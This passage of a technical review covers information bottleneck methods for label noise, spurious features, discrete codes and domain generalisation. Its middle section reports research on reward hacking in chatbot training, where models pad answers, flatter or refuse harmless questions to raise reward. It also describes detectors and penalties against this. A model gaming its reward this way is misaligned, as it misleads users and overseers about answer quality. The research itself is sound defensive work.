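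The proposed remedy, LaT-IB, has two encoders, one for information about the correct labels and one for information about the mistakes. It first trains the correct-label encoder on all the labels. It then treats an example as correctly labelled if its code is informative about the label and the two encoders produce similar codes, and as mislabelled if the opposite holds. In the last stage, it penalizes information that the two codes share beyond the label. The method therefore depends on networks tending to fit correct labels before wrong ones.

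The next table compares its accuracy, in percent, with that of VIB alone and of VIB after a separate method, ProMix, has cleaned the labels. All four data sets contain real human labelling mistakes.

| Data set | VIB | ProMix, then VIB | LaT-IB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, combined labels | 86.1 | 92.4 | 94.2 |
| CIFAR-10N, worst labels | 73.8 | 91.2 | 88.0 |
| CIFAR-100N | 53.3 | 63.9 | 63.6 |
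| Animal-10N | 76.3 | 85.5 | 88.5 |

The paper proves that cleaning the labels first is at best as good as a single-stage method, provided both remove noise equally well. In practice they don't remove it equally well, and ProMix did better on the worst labels.

### What environments, interventions and nuisance labels require

Defenders of the bottleneck can reply that other information, such as environment labels, can identify spurious features, and that the penalty was never meant to do so on its own. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, tested IRM on text by adding misleading features to three data sets in three ways. In one, they inserted words that agreed with the label 70% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and never in the test data. IRM was 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points more accurate than ordinary training on the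 test data in all nine combinations. On data like the training data, it was 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate because it did not rely on features that still predicted the label there.

IRM did not need a list of the misleading words, but its environments had to differ in how well those words predicted the label. Grunenwald and colleagues designed their environments to differ in this way. They report that earlier studies with naturally occurring groups, such as genres of text, found little or no benefit, while environments built around a known bias worked better. So in practice, someone often has to suspect the spurious feature before choosing the environments.

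Interventions do not require several environments, but someone must be able to change one feature, leave the rest alone and judge the result. This is feasible when the feature is the background behind a cow, but harder with Deng and Jia's method, which pushes abstract directions of the input to extreme values, because the altered photograph may not show anything a person can label.

Labels for the nuisance give the most direct control. In the first example of this section, the background code contains 0.47 bits about the background beyond what the animal reveals, while the outline code contains none. Subtracting this quantity from the objective at β = 0.25 lowers the background code's score from 0.28 to −0.19 and leaves the outline code's at 0.03, so the outline code now scores higher. But this works only if the training data include some exceptions, such as cows on sand. If the background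 always matched the animal, the penalty would be zero, as it is for the tinted blood-cell images.

Removing all information about the background is a stricter goal, and it conflicts with the task because the animal alone partly reveals the background. Jaiswal, Moyer and colleagues (2020) pursue this goal in *Invariant Representations through Adversarial Forgetting* for attributes such as age, which a designer may want to exclude even if they are predictive. One network encodes the whole input, and a second produces a mask of numbers between 0 and 1 that multiplies the code. An adversary is trained to predict the attribute from the masked code, and its gradients are used to train the mask network but not the encoder.

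On census records, new probes predicted the age group from the masked code with 67% accuracy, the same as always choosing the more common group, and income predictions were 85% accurate. Three earlier methods hid age about as well, but their income accuracy was between 69% and 76%. Always choosing the more common income group gives about 75%, so their codes had kept little useful information. A probe accuracy of 67% does not prove that age information was completely removed, since a code can change the odds of each age group without changing which one is more likely.

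These methods all need labels for the attribute during training, but Grunenwald and colleagues also describe two that do not. The first gives more weight to examples that an ordinary model misclassifies, such as cows on sand. If some labels are wrong, these examples are likely to include mislabelled ones. The second deliberately trains a biased model to find such exceptions, and relies on the spurious feature being easier to learn than the real one.

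## Reward models for language models: filtering out response length

Answer length is a spurious feature in the data that developers use to train chatbots. People who compare two answers often choose the more detailed one, and detailed answers tend to be longer. Length therefore helps predict their choice, even when the extra words add nothing.

Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, a network that reads a question and an answer and gives the answer a score. If R(x₁) is the score of the preferred answer and R(x₂) that of the rejected one, the usual loss is

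−log σ(R(x₁) − R(x₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

The function σ turns the difference in scores into a predicted probability that people prefer x₁. A lead of 1 point gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chatbot's language model so that its answers score higher.

If longer answers get higher rewards, the language model can raise its reward by padding. This is a form of reward hacking, in which the reward rises but the quality people care about does not. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), a standard training method doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers on one benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A method that rescales the reward to discourage padding kept the average at 1,178 tokens and still raised the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8.

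### A bottleneck inside the reward model

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, put a VIB inside the reward model. The encoder is a language model with an extra layer that outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each component of the code. A small decoder g computes the score from a noisy draw z. For a pair of answers with draws z₁ and z₂, the loss is

−log σ(g(z₁) − g(z₂)) + β [KL(p(z|x₁)‖r(z)) + KL(p(z|x₂)‖r(z))]

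The reference distribution r(z) is a standard normal. Miao and colleagues aim to penalise I(Z;X|Y), the excess information that Fischer's method targets, but their derivation replaces it with the larger quantity I(Z;X). They therefore end up with the ordinary VIB penalty, which also penalises information that predicts the preference.

The best setting was a code of 128 components with β = 0.1. An empty code gives each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, so its loss is ln 2 = 0.69 nats. At β = 0.1, the best code can therefore have a total penalty of at most 6.9 nats, or 10 bits, for the two answers. This is very little for whole paragraphs of text, but enough for a rough record of their lengths.

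To observe reward hacking directly, Miao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a large reward model and trained smaller reward models on its choices. Late in training, an ordinary small model's scores kept rising while the large model's scores fell. With InfoRM as the small model, both kept rising, even when a quarter of the training labels were deliberately wrong.

### Judged quality and answer length

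In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), Miao, Ding and colleagues extended the tests to four language models. They trained the reward models on human comparisons of how helpful and how harmless answers were. GPT-4 then judged the final answers, seeing each pair in both orders.

The table gives the percentage of comparisons that InfoRM won and lost; the rest were ties. The comparisons are against a standard reward model alone and one with a drift penalty, a common safeguard that keeps the language model's word probabilities close to their values before reinforcement learning.

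| Language model | Helpfulness: standard | Helpfulness: with drift penalty | Harmlessness: standard | Harmlessness: with drift penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 58.5 – 13.9 | 64.4 – 9.9 | 63.6 – 7.6 | 34.9 – 28.4 |
| Llama3-8B | 40.5 – 20.1 | 63.1 – 12.1 | 69.2 – 6.5 | 25.1 – 27.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 75.5 – 8.6 | 70.5 – 9.1 | 68.6 – 9.5 | 37.6 – 32.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.1 – 13.4 | 62.1 – 14.7 | 69.7 – 5.9 | 29.7 – 37.8 |

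InfoRM clearly beat the standard reward model everywhere. On harmlessness, however, the drift penalty did about as well, and with Qwen2.5 it did better.

The bottleneck barely changed the reward models' accuracy on comparisons like those in training. On RewardBench, a benchmark with different data, it raised accuracy from 64.9% to 68.7% for Llama2 and from 77.3% to 78.5% for Qwen2.5. This pattern is consistent with InfoRM relying less on features specific to the training data.

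In the 2025 study, Llama2 also gave substantially shorter answers after training with InfoRM than with the standard reward model, on both sets of questions tested. The 2024 study found the same on a dozen sets. Both studies show the lengths in graphs without stating the averages.

Quality judgments can depend on response length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes a model whose win rate on a benchmark meant to correct for length varied between 23% and 29% when only the requested length changed. If GPT-4 favours longer answers, InfoRM won despite that bias.

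### Hacked answers as outliers in the code

Miao and colleagues also used the code to detect reward hacking. They computed the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the codes for answers that the language model gave before reinforcement learning. For each later answer, they measured the Mahalanobis distance

D(z) = √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)]

This distance accounts for how much each direction normally varies. Suppose two uncorrelated components have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A shift of 0.5 in the first gives a distance of 0.5, while the same shift in the second gives a distance of 5.

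GPT-4 separately labelled an answer as hacked if it was severely repetitive, refused a harmless question out of caution, or strayed far from the question. Across the four language models and fifteen data sets, Miao and colleagues found that hacked answers were much further from the original answers than normal ones were. Euclidean distance did not separate the two groups in the case they tested. Outliers in a standard reward model's internal representation were not a reliable sign of hacking.

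As a warning signal, they tracked the share of answers with unusually large distances, meaning distances that would be exceeded less than 1% of the time if the original codes followed a Gaussian distribution. With a standard reward model, this share stayed low at first and then rose sharply. Stopping training at that point gave better answers than using the drift penalty.

The distance can also serve as a regulariser if the language model is trained to maximise the score minus γD(z), which discourages answers with unusual codes. On harmlessness, answers trained with the regulariser won 35% to 44% of comparisons against InfoRM alone and lost 16% to 20%. The gain on helpfulness was smaller, with 26% to 32% won and 19% to 28% lost. The regulariser also shortened answers further, but this is weak evidence that the code had lost information about length, because the regulariser directly keeps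 answers close to the original ones.

### Whether the code still contains length

Miao and colleagues interpret the shorter answers as evidence that the bottleneck filters out irrelevant information. But the language model receives only the score from the reward model, so answers would also stay short if the code contained the length and the decoder didn't use it. The shorter answers are therefore evidence about the reward rather than the code, though the reward is what matters for preventing padding.

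Neither study reports a probe that predicts an answer's length from its code. The outlier results suggest such a probe might succeed, at least on extreme answers. The detector works because the code distinguishes hacked answers from normal ones. Some hacked answers were repetitive, and repetition usually makes answers longer.

A probe would also have to allow for some legitimate information about length, because Miao and colleagues accept that detail is relevant to preference and object only to rewarding length for its own sake. The conditional method described earlier could do this by treating the answer's quality as the intended content, but it would require separate quality ratings that do not themselves reward length.

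In theory, there is little reason to expect a bottleneck to remove all information about length, because length helps predict the preference label. Suppose the only available feature of a pair is which answer is longer. If people prefer the longer answer 70% of the time, the exact bottleneck objective keeps some information about length whenever β is below 0.16. If they prefer it 60% of the time, the threshold is 0.04. Each threshold is the squared correlation between the feature and the label, as in the Gaussian case. At β = 0.1, the penalty would remove all information about length in the 60% case but only some of it in the 70% case.

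InfoRM encodes each answer separately and has many features to choose from, so these thresholds are only a guide. The same calculation applies to features that reflect real quality, so a sign of factual accuracy that predicted the preference 60% of the time would disappear at the same β as an equally predictive length cue.

### Penalising a named bias

In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) argue that InfoRM's general compression cannot guarantee the removal of a bias that the objective does not constrain. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) similarly criticise bottleneck methods for relying on an implicit notion of relevance. They propose a code with few active, non-negative components, but this does not specifically target length either.

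Li and colleagues' method, DIR, penalises information about a bias that the designer names. For length, the attribute b records whether the preferred answer is the longer one. A second network q tries to predict b from h, the difference between the reward model's representations of the two answers. The loss is

−log σ(R(x₁) − R(x₂)) + λ {E[log q(b|h)] − E[log q(b′|h)]}

Here b′ is the attribute of a randomly chosen pair. The term in braces is large when q gives the correct attribute a much higher probability than a random one. When q is accurate, the term is an upper bound on the true information. For example, if both attributes are equally common and q is right 90% of the time, with 90% confidence, the term is about 1.3 bits, while the true information is 0.53 bits. If q fails to learn, the term can be zero even though h reveals the attribute, so this method shares a weakness of adversarial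 training. Li and colleagues update q repeatedly to keep it accurate.

Reward models trained on 80,000 comparisons with the standard loss had a correlation of 0.533 between score and length on a separate benchmark. Training with DIR reduced this to 0.468, the lowest of the methods compared. A linear relation with length explained 28% of the variance in scores with the standard loss and 22% with DIR. Most of the correlation remained even though the penalty targeted length. Some of it may be legitimate, since a fuller answer can be better.

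The effect on the language model was clearer. Llama 3.1's answers averaged 679 tokens after training with DIR, compared with 754 for the baseline, and another language model rated the DIR answers better in 54.3% of comparisons. On a benchmark that corrects for length, the DIR version won 19.7% of comparisons with GPT-4, versus 11.0% for a version trained with InfoRM.

A planted bias allows a more direct comparison because it is known to be irrelevant. Li and colleagues added the sentence "Yes, you are right." to one answer in 80% of the training pairs, and 70% of the time they added it to the preferred answer. They then tested whether the reward models could still identify the better answer when the worse one began with this sentence.

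| Reward model | Accuracy on unaltered answers | Accuracy with the sentence on the worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.4% | 79.7% |
| InfoRM | 86.4% | 84.0% |
| DIR | 87.2% | 86.2% |

The added sentence lowered the standard model's score by 6.7 percentage points, InfoRM's by 2.4 and DIR's by 1.0. InfoRM had no label for the bias, so its smaller drop is better evidence for general compression than the shorter answers are. In one setting with fewer altered pairs, InfoRM outperformed DIR on the altered answers, 86.6% to 85.1%.

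Removing length information more strongly, by raising λ from 1 to 10, increased accuracy on the hard part of a benchmark from 47.9% to 64.4% but lowered it on the easy part from 88.9% to 74.9%. Overall accuracy on RewardBench also fell considerably.

Penalising several biases at once also weakens the removal of each. In a test with 40% of pairs altered, penalising length alone lowered the correlation between score and length from 0.48 to 0.42, while penalising both length and flattery lowered it only to 0.44. Accuracy on the altered answers was 82.6% for the standard model, 88.6% with the flattery penalty alone and 84.4% with both penalties.

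*Reward Bias Substitution* argues that when a designer corrects only one bias, optimisation pressure shifts to others. Once padding no longer raises the reward, a language model may learn to use flattery or formatting instead, if the reward model still favours them.

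## Nuisances that were absent from training

Padding and flattery occur in the comparisons that train a reward model, but an encoder in use also receives inputs with nuisances that were absent from its training data. A known nuisance can take a new value, as when a speech encoder trained on 100 people receives another person's voice. A nuisance can also be of a new kind, such as fog when every training photograph was clear. Finally, familiar values can occur in a new combination, such as a cow on sand when the training photographs showed cows only on grass.

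### What the invariance theorem leaves open

The theorem bounds I(Z;N), the mutual information between the representation Z and the nuisance N, under the distribution that produced the training data. Mutual information is an average over the values of N, weighted by how often each occurs. A value that never occurs under that distribution adds nothing to the average, so the encoder can map inputs with that value to any representation without changing I(Z;N).

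Suppose an encoder measures x = s + v, where s is 2 for one sentence and −2 for another, and v depends on the speaker. The code is the sign of x. The training data contain two speakers, with v = 0.5 and v = −0.5, so the code carries one bit about the sentence and nothing about the speaker. It is sufficient, minimal and invariant. The code still identifies the sentence for a new speaker with v = 1, because x is then 3 or −1. But for a speaker with v = 3, x is 5 or 1, so the code is positive for both sentences. If this speaker and the original two are equally common, the code carries 0.25 bits about who is speaking.

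The guarantee gives no protection against a new kind of nuisance. If fog never occurs in the training data, the fog variable N is constant and has zero entropy, so I(Z;N) = 0 during training for every encoder, including one that fails completely in fog.

The theorem is more useful for new combinations of a label and a nuisance value. It assumes that the nuisance is independent of the label, which implies that every label occurs with every nuisance value. Under that assumption, a combination can be missing only from the finite training sample, and the theorem still covers it. If cows never stand on sand in the underlying distribution either, the background is a spurious feature, as discussed in the earlier section on nuisances that predict the label. A missing combination of two nuisances, such as a known speaker and a known room that were never recorded together, counts as a new value of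 the pair.

### Small shifts vanish and larger ones change the code

Rounding to the nearest codebook vector offers some protection even against nuisances that were absent from training. If a new nuisance moves the encoder's output but the nearest codebook vector stays the same, the decoder receives the same input as it would have without the nuisance.

Let d₁ and d₂ be the distances from the output to the nearest codebook vector and to another one, and let D be the distance between these two vectors. The output can move in any direction by up to

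(d₂² − d₁²) / (2D)

before the other vector becomes the nearer one. In the earlier example with three codes, the output (0.8, 0.6) rounds to (1, 1), and the closest competitor is (0, 0). The margin is (1.00 − 0.20) / (2 × 1.41) = 0.28. The table compares a shift just below this margin with one just above it.

| Shift | Shifted output | Change in the unrounded output | Chosen vector | Change in what the decoder receives |
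|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.19, −0.19) | (0.61, 0.41) | 0.27 | (1, 1) | 0 |
| (−0.21, −0.21) | (0.59, 0.39) | 0.30 | (0, 0) | 1.41 |

The codebook removes the smaller shift but makes the slightly larger one almost five times as large as it would be in a continuous code. Whether a codebook helps therefore depends on how large the shifts from new nuisances are relative to the outputs' distance from the cell boundaries. A longer sequence of codes is also more likely to contain at least one change. If a new microphone changes each code independently with a probability of 2%, at least one of 50 codes changes 64% of the time.

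A noisy code responds more gradually to a new nuisance than a quantised code does. If the nuisance moves the mean by a small fraction of the noise level, the shift is hard to detect from one draw, but it never vanishes entirely. A large shift can also give the decoder of a variational information bottleneck (VIB) a vector far from any it received in training, whereas a quantiser always returns a vector from its codebook.

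### A bound for discrete codes

Liu, Lamb and colleagues (2021), in *Discrete-Valued Neural Communication*, gave a statistical argument for rounding. They split a vector into G segments and round each one to the nearest of L codes in a shared codebook, which gives L^G possible results. Let φ be any function of the rounded vector, such as the loss of the rest of the network, with a size of at most α. For each possible code, they compare its contribution to the expected value of φ with its contribution to the average over n training examples. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the two differ for every code by at most

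α √[(G ln L + ln(2/δ)) / (2n)]

All inputs that receive the same code have the same φ. The difference is therefore φ for that code times the gap between the code's true probability and its frequency in the sample. Hoeffding's inequality limits how large this gap is likely to be, and covering all L^G codes at once adds the term G ln L, which is the capacity of the code in nats.

For a continuous vector of m numbers and length at most R, Liu and colleagues divide the space into small balls. The corresponding bound is

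α √[(m ln(4√(nm)) + ln(2/δ)) / (2n)] + ςR/√n

The term ς depends on how quickly φ changes within a ball and what share of the examples fall there. Rounding removes this last term because φ cannot vary among inputs with the same code. Their illustration uses G = 15 and L = 30 for the discrete code and m = 100,000 for the continuous one. With 10,000 examples, α = 1 and δ = 0.05, the discrete bound is 0.05. The first term of the continuous bound alone is 7.7, so that bound does not restrict a loss between 0 and 1.

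However, the result assumes that the codebook is fixed beforehand and that the examples are independent draws from the same distribution as future inputs. It therefore covers new examples with the kinds of nuisance found in training. If fog moves many images into other cells, the cell frequencies in the training sample no longer estimate the frequencies in the foggy images, and the bound does not apply. A looser upper bound for continuous codes also does not prove that they generalise worse.

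The bound also covers only one code at a time, whereas the total loss is a sum over all codes, about 10²² in the illustration. *Task-Driven Discrete Representation Learning* (Vuong, 2025) bounds a part of the total loss that comes from assigning inputs to codes. The number of examples needed for that bound grows with the square of the number of codes.

A smaller codebook tightens these bounds but can raise the training loss. *Adaptive Discrete Communication Bottlenecks with Dynamic Vector Quantization* (Liu, Lamb and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses a network that selects one of several quantisers for each input, with a penalty on the selected quantiser's capacity. If 90% of inputs need 10 nats and the rest need 50, the main term of the paper's bound is about half what it would be if every input used 50. Each additional quantiser increases another term, which limits how many can usefully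 be added.

### Longer sequences and fewer objects

The experiments in *Discrete-Valued Neural Communication* go beyond its theorem because the test inputs differ from the training inputs. The method rounds the vectors that a network's components exchange. In one task, a recurrent network adds up a sequence of numbers followed by a run of meaningless filler symbols. The number of filler symbols differs between training and testing, so a known nuisance takes a new value. Liu and colleagues report that rounding improved results significantly, but they show this in a graph without stating averages. Rounding also helped moderately when a network read handwritten digits pixel by pixel at resolutions absent from training. In a third task, it helped a network trained on scenes with five objects to predict movement in scenes with two or three.

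One experiment tested next-state prediction in eight Atari games, using test sequences that began at a different frame from the training sequences. The average score, for which higher is better, rose in every game. It went from 0.14 to 0.30 in Pong, from 0.05 to 0.08 in Space Invaders and from 0.92 to 0.95 in Boxing. By the reported p-values, the difference was significant at the 5% level in five of them.

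The baseline in these tests is the same network without rounding, so its code is continuous. The rounded version beat it over a wide range of values of G and L, so the gain did not require careful tuning. But the baseline had no comparable limit on information, such as added noise, so we cannot tell how much of the gain came from rounding itself and how much from the smaller capacity.

Liu and colleagues also chose tasks in which the components exchange naturally discrete information, such as whether another object blocks the way. The position of the quantiser also mattered. In the adding task, rounding the inputs or the recurrent state helped much less than rounding the exchanged vectors. In the graph networks, rounding each edge's message before summing them gave significantly worse results than rounding the sum.

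### Keys that stay fixed

Träuble, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Discrete Key-Value Bottleneck*, extended the theory to shifted inputs. Their image classifier works in four steps:

1. A frozen, pretrained encoder turns the image into a vector.
2. Fixed random matrices project this vector to 256 short vectors of 14 numbers each.
3. Each short vector selects the nearest of 4,096 keys in its own codebook.
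4. Each selected key retrieves a value, which is a list of ten numbers, and the average of the 256 values gives the scores for ten classes.

The keys come from unlabelled images and then stay fixed, so training on the task changes only the values. The paper's theorem bounds the expected loss on shifted inputs by the training loss, a term that shrinks with more data, and a term B for the effect of the shift. If the shift never changes which keys an input selects, B is zero. For a continuous model, B is generally positive, and the bound also includes a term for the model's complexity.

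This is a more general form of the rounding argument and has the same weakness. The theorem does not establish how often a real nuisance leaves the keys unchanged. Its constant can also grow with the number of regions the keys divide the inputs into.

The model can carry 256 × 12 = 3,072 bits per image, while ten classes need only about 3.3 bits, so small capacity does not explain any robustness it has. Averaging the values may help more. If a new nuisance changes three of the 256 keys, the other 253 values are still correct, and the class scores change little.

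Träuble and colleagues tested robustness by adding random noise to either the pixels or the encoder's output, at levels spanning three orders of magnitude. Accuracy stayed almost constant until the noise level exceeded 0.1, a level at which a person can barely recognise the image. They report no results for a continuous classifier under the same noise, so the test cannot show that the keys caused the robustness. The pretrained encoder may remove much of the pixel noise, and a linear classifier might also stay accurate when noise is added to the encoder's output.

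The main experiments do include continuous classifiers, but those experiments test forgetting. When the ten classes of CIFAR-10 arrived two at a time, a linear classifier on the same features lost the earlier classes, while the key-value model reached the same final accuracy as with all classes at once. With one encoder, the key-value model reached 77.3%, compared with 71% for the best previous method in this setting. But when all the classes were available together, the linear classifier could do better, because rounding lowers the key-value model's accuracy.

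Keys set using images from other collections, including some with different resolutions and scenes, worked almost as well as keys set using CIFAR-10 images. A codebook can therefore be useful on a data set that wasn't used to build it, at least if the encoder's features suit both data sets.

### Unseen image domains

Researchers in domain generalisation train a classifier on images from several sources and test it on another. In the PACS data set, the sources are photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. A classifier trained on three of these styles has to recognise the same kinds of objects in the fourth.

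In *Domain Generalization via Discrete Codebook Learning*, Long, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue that quantisation, which replaces nearby feature values with a single one, brings the feature distributions of different sources closer together. They state a theorem that quantisation cannot increase the distance between two distributions. They call this the Wasserstein distance, but their formula compares the distributions point by point, which amounts to total variation. No processing of the features, discrete or continuous, can increase total variation.

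The usual Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, and rounding can increase it. Suppose the feature is always 0.49 in photographs and 0.51 in sketches, and two cells with centres at 0.25 and 0.75 meet at 0.5. The two values fall in different cells, so rounding each to its cell's centre increases the distance from 0.02 to 0.5.

In the experiments, the encoder turns an image into a 7 by 7 grid of features and rounds each feature to one of 256 codes, so the codes can carry at most 392 bits per image. The method builds on FACT, which uses continuous features. The table gives the average accuracy on the unseen source, in percent.

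| Data set | FACT, continuous | With a codebook |
|---|---|---|
| PACS, four artistic styles | 83.07 | 84.47 |
| Terra Incognita, wild animals in different places | 43.87 | 46.63 |
| VLCS, photographs from four collections | 77.00 | 78.36 |

Accuracy was 1.4 to 2.8 points higher with rounding than with a continuous code. The two methods were otherwise fairly similar, but tuning may account for part of the gain, since Long and colleagues made the weight of one loss term a hundred times larger on two of the data sets than on PACS. Accuracy also depended on how they updated the codebook. On PACS, it was about 84.5% with running averages but 82.8% with gradient descent, slightly below FACT.

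Vuong instead used a codebook to divide each class into smaller groups of similar images. Adversarial training then made the features from different sources indistinguishable within each group. Compared with ordinary training, accuracy on the unseen source rose from 88.1% to 88.7% on PACS, from 79.1% to 79.4% on VLCS and from 70.6% to 72.1% on OfficeHome, a set of everyday objects. But during training the classifier read the continuous features as well as the codes, so these gains may come from better grouping rather than from rounding.

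Another of Vuong's experiments compares discrete and continuous codes more directly. An agent had to find its way around a 10 by 10 grid using noisy images. When the encoder had only 3,000 or 10,000 training examples, the agent performed better with discrete codes. With enough data, it did best with the continuous code. This fits the statistical argument that a small code needs fewer examples. However, the noise was of the same kind in training and testing, so the experiment doesn't show how either code handles a new kind of noise.

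### Unseen recordings and voices

Crossing a cell boundary does less harm if the decoder can tolerate small errors in the code. Zhai, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *VP-VAE*, train for this by replacing the quantiser with random displacements. They estimate how far rounding with K codes would typically move a vector, displace it at random within that distance, and reject displacements that would lead to unlikely vectors. They build a codebook only after training, by clustering the encoder's outputs.

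They trained speech models on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, and tested them on Common Voice, which volunteers recorded. The table compares their method with finite scalar quantisation, each with 16,384 codes. Intelligibility is an automatic score with a maximum of 1. The bits per code are entropies calculated from the reported figures on codebook use.

| Quantiser | Intelligibility, LibriSpeech | Intelligibility, Common Voice | Bits per code, LibriSpeech | Bits per code, Common Voice |
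|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite scalar quantisation | 0.923 | 0.872 | 7.9 | 9.7 |
| VP-VAE | 0.934 | 0.900 | 9.5 | 11.0 |

Training with displacements reduced the loss of intelligibility on the new recordings from 0.05 to 0.03. These comparisons include only quantisers, so they do not show whether a continuous code would lose more or less intelligibility. They also measure reconstruction, and a model that reconstructs an unfamiliar recording well has preserved its nuisances as well as its words.

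The codes for the new recordings were spread more evenly over the codebook, which raised the entropy by about 1.5 bits per code. A code can therefore carry more information about new inputs than its entropy on the training data, up to its capacity, which is 14 bits here.

Williams, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Disentangled Phone and Speaker Representations in a Semi-Supervised VQ-VAE Paradigm*, report that the original VQ-VAE also generalises poorly to unseen speakers and unseen content. One likely reason is that its decoder takes a speaker label, and a new speaker has no label. The researchers added a second encoder with its own codebook to represent the voice over a whole recording, while the existing codebook represents the sounds. This improved the estimated quality of the speech, its similarity to the speaker and its intelligibility.

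The sound codes may still contain information about a new voice. An unfamiliar voice may push some sounds across cell boundaries and change their codes, much as fast or unusual speech led to wrong codes in the experiments of Torres and colleagues. The pattern of these changes could identify the speaker. Testing this would require training a probe on the codes of people absent from the encoder's training data.

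### Why keeping a single cue is risky

Jeong, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Multiple Reliability Measures via Nuisance-extended Information Bottleneck*, object to minimality itself, arguing that a robust code should keep every cue to the label. If several cues are each sufficient, a code that keeps only one can be minimal and sufficient, but it fails when a new corruption destroys that cue.

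Suppose the ears, muzzle and tail each perfectly identify an animal as a cat or a dog in the training photographs. A new corruption then makes the ears look like a cat's or a dog's at random. The decoder takes a majority vote and guesses if there is a tie.

| What Z contains | I(Z;X) in training | Training accuracy | Accuracy with corrupted ears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ears | 1 bit | 100% | 50% |
| Ears and muzzle | 1 bit | 100% | 75% |
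| Ears, muzzle and tail | 1 bit | 100% | 100% |

The three cues always agree in training, so together they carry only one bit, and the exact bottleneck objective gives all three codes the same score. The VIB penalty, by contrast, doubles if the encoder gives a second cue its own component with the same means and noise as the first, and the predictions hardly improve. An encoder could add the cues together in one component without increasing the penalty, but this would not lower the loss.

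### Adding a nuisance code

Jeong and colleagues' remedy adds a second code, V, for the nuisance. The encoder should maximise

I(Z;Y) − βI(Z;X) − I(V;Y) + αI(X;Z,V)

The last term requires the two codes together to describe the whole input, and the third keeps information about the label out of V. Every cue to the label therefore has to go into Z, even if Z already contains another cue. In practice, the classifier reads only Z, while a decoder rebuilds the image from both codes. One adversary is trained to predict the label from V, and a second pushes the two codes towards independent normal distributions.

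A lemma in the paper states that Z keeps all the label information in a corrupted image under three conditions: the two codes determine the image, V is independent of the label, and V is independent of Z. These conditions are not sufficient. If Z and V are independent fair bits and the label is 1 exactly when they match, all three conditions hold, but Z alone contains no information about the label. The lemma requires the stronger condition that V is independent of Z and the label jointly. The conditions must also hold for corrupted images, but training can enforce them only on clean ones.

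The method nevertheless improved robustness in the experiments. One test used MNIST-C, which applies 15 corruptions to handwritten digits. Jeong and colleagues trained every network on digits without these corruptions. The table shows the percentage error for some of the corruptions, and the average over all 15 corruptions and the clean images.

| Test images | Ordinary training | VIB | With a nuisance code |
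|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| Motion blur | 46.5 | 71.8 | 27.1 |
| Random bright and dark pixels | 69.6 | 73.5 | 48.8 |
| Edges only | 44.1 | 44.0 | 25.9 |
| Zigzag line | 27.3 | 28.5 | 33.9 |
| Stripe | 76.6 | 78.1 | 82.0 |
| Fog | 88.7 | 89.8 | 89.7 |
| Average | 34.5 | 37.6 | 29.8 |

Without the clean images, the average error is 36.7% for ordinary training, 40.1% for VIB and 31.7% with the nuisance code. Jeong and colleagues report that varying VIB's β could not match the gain from the nuisance code. The network with the nuisance code had lower error than ordinary training on nine corruptions and higher error on six. In fog, all three networks were close to guessing among ten digits.

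On corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, the average error was 16.0% with ordinary training, 15.2% with VIB and 12.3% with the nuisance code. On CIFAR-100, it was 41.3% with ordinary training, 42.2% with VIB and 35.8% with the nuisance code.

Ablations give some evidence about why the method works. With a different network on CIFAR-10, raising β from 0.0001 to 0.01 increased the error on corrupted images from 23.3% to 26.3%, as expected if stronger compression removes redundant cues. Removing the pixel reconstruction loss raised the error to 29.2%, but removing the loss that makes the two codes independent lowered it to 22.4%, even though the lemma requires independence.

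Widening the range of training images can help more than changing the code. PixMix, which mixes training photographs with fractals and other patterns, reduced the error on corrupted CIFAR-10 images to 10.3% without any bottleneck. Adding the nuisance code reduced it to 8.1%. PixMix helped less with other changes to the test images. On CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected set of test photographs, the error was 13.1% with PixMix alone and 11.6% with the nuisance code alone.

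The nuisance code also helped with new combinations of object and background. On a benchmark with randomly chosen backgrounds, it raised accuracy over ordinary training from 77.8% to 80.5% for a smaller network and from 80.1% to 81.8% for a larger one. Jeong and colleagues did not probe Z for information about the background. A code that keeps more cues to the animal may also keep more details that vary with those cues, so it may be more robust to a new nuisance without containing less information about it.
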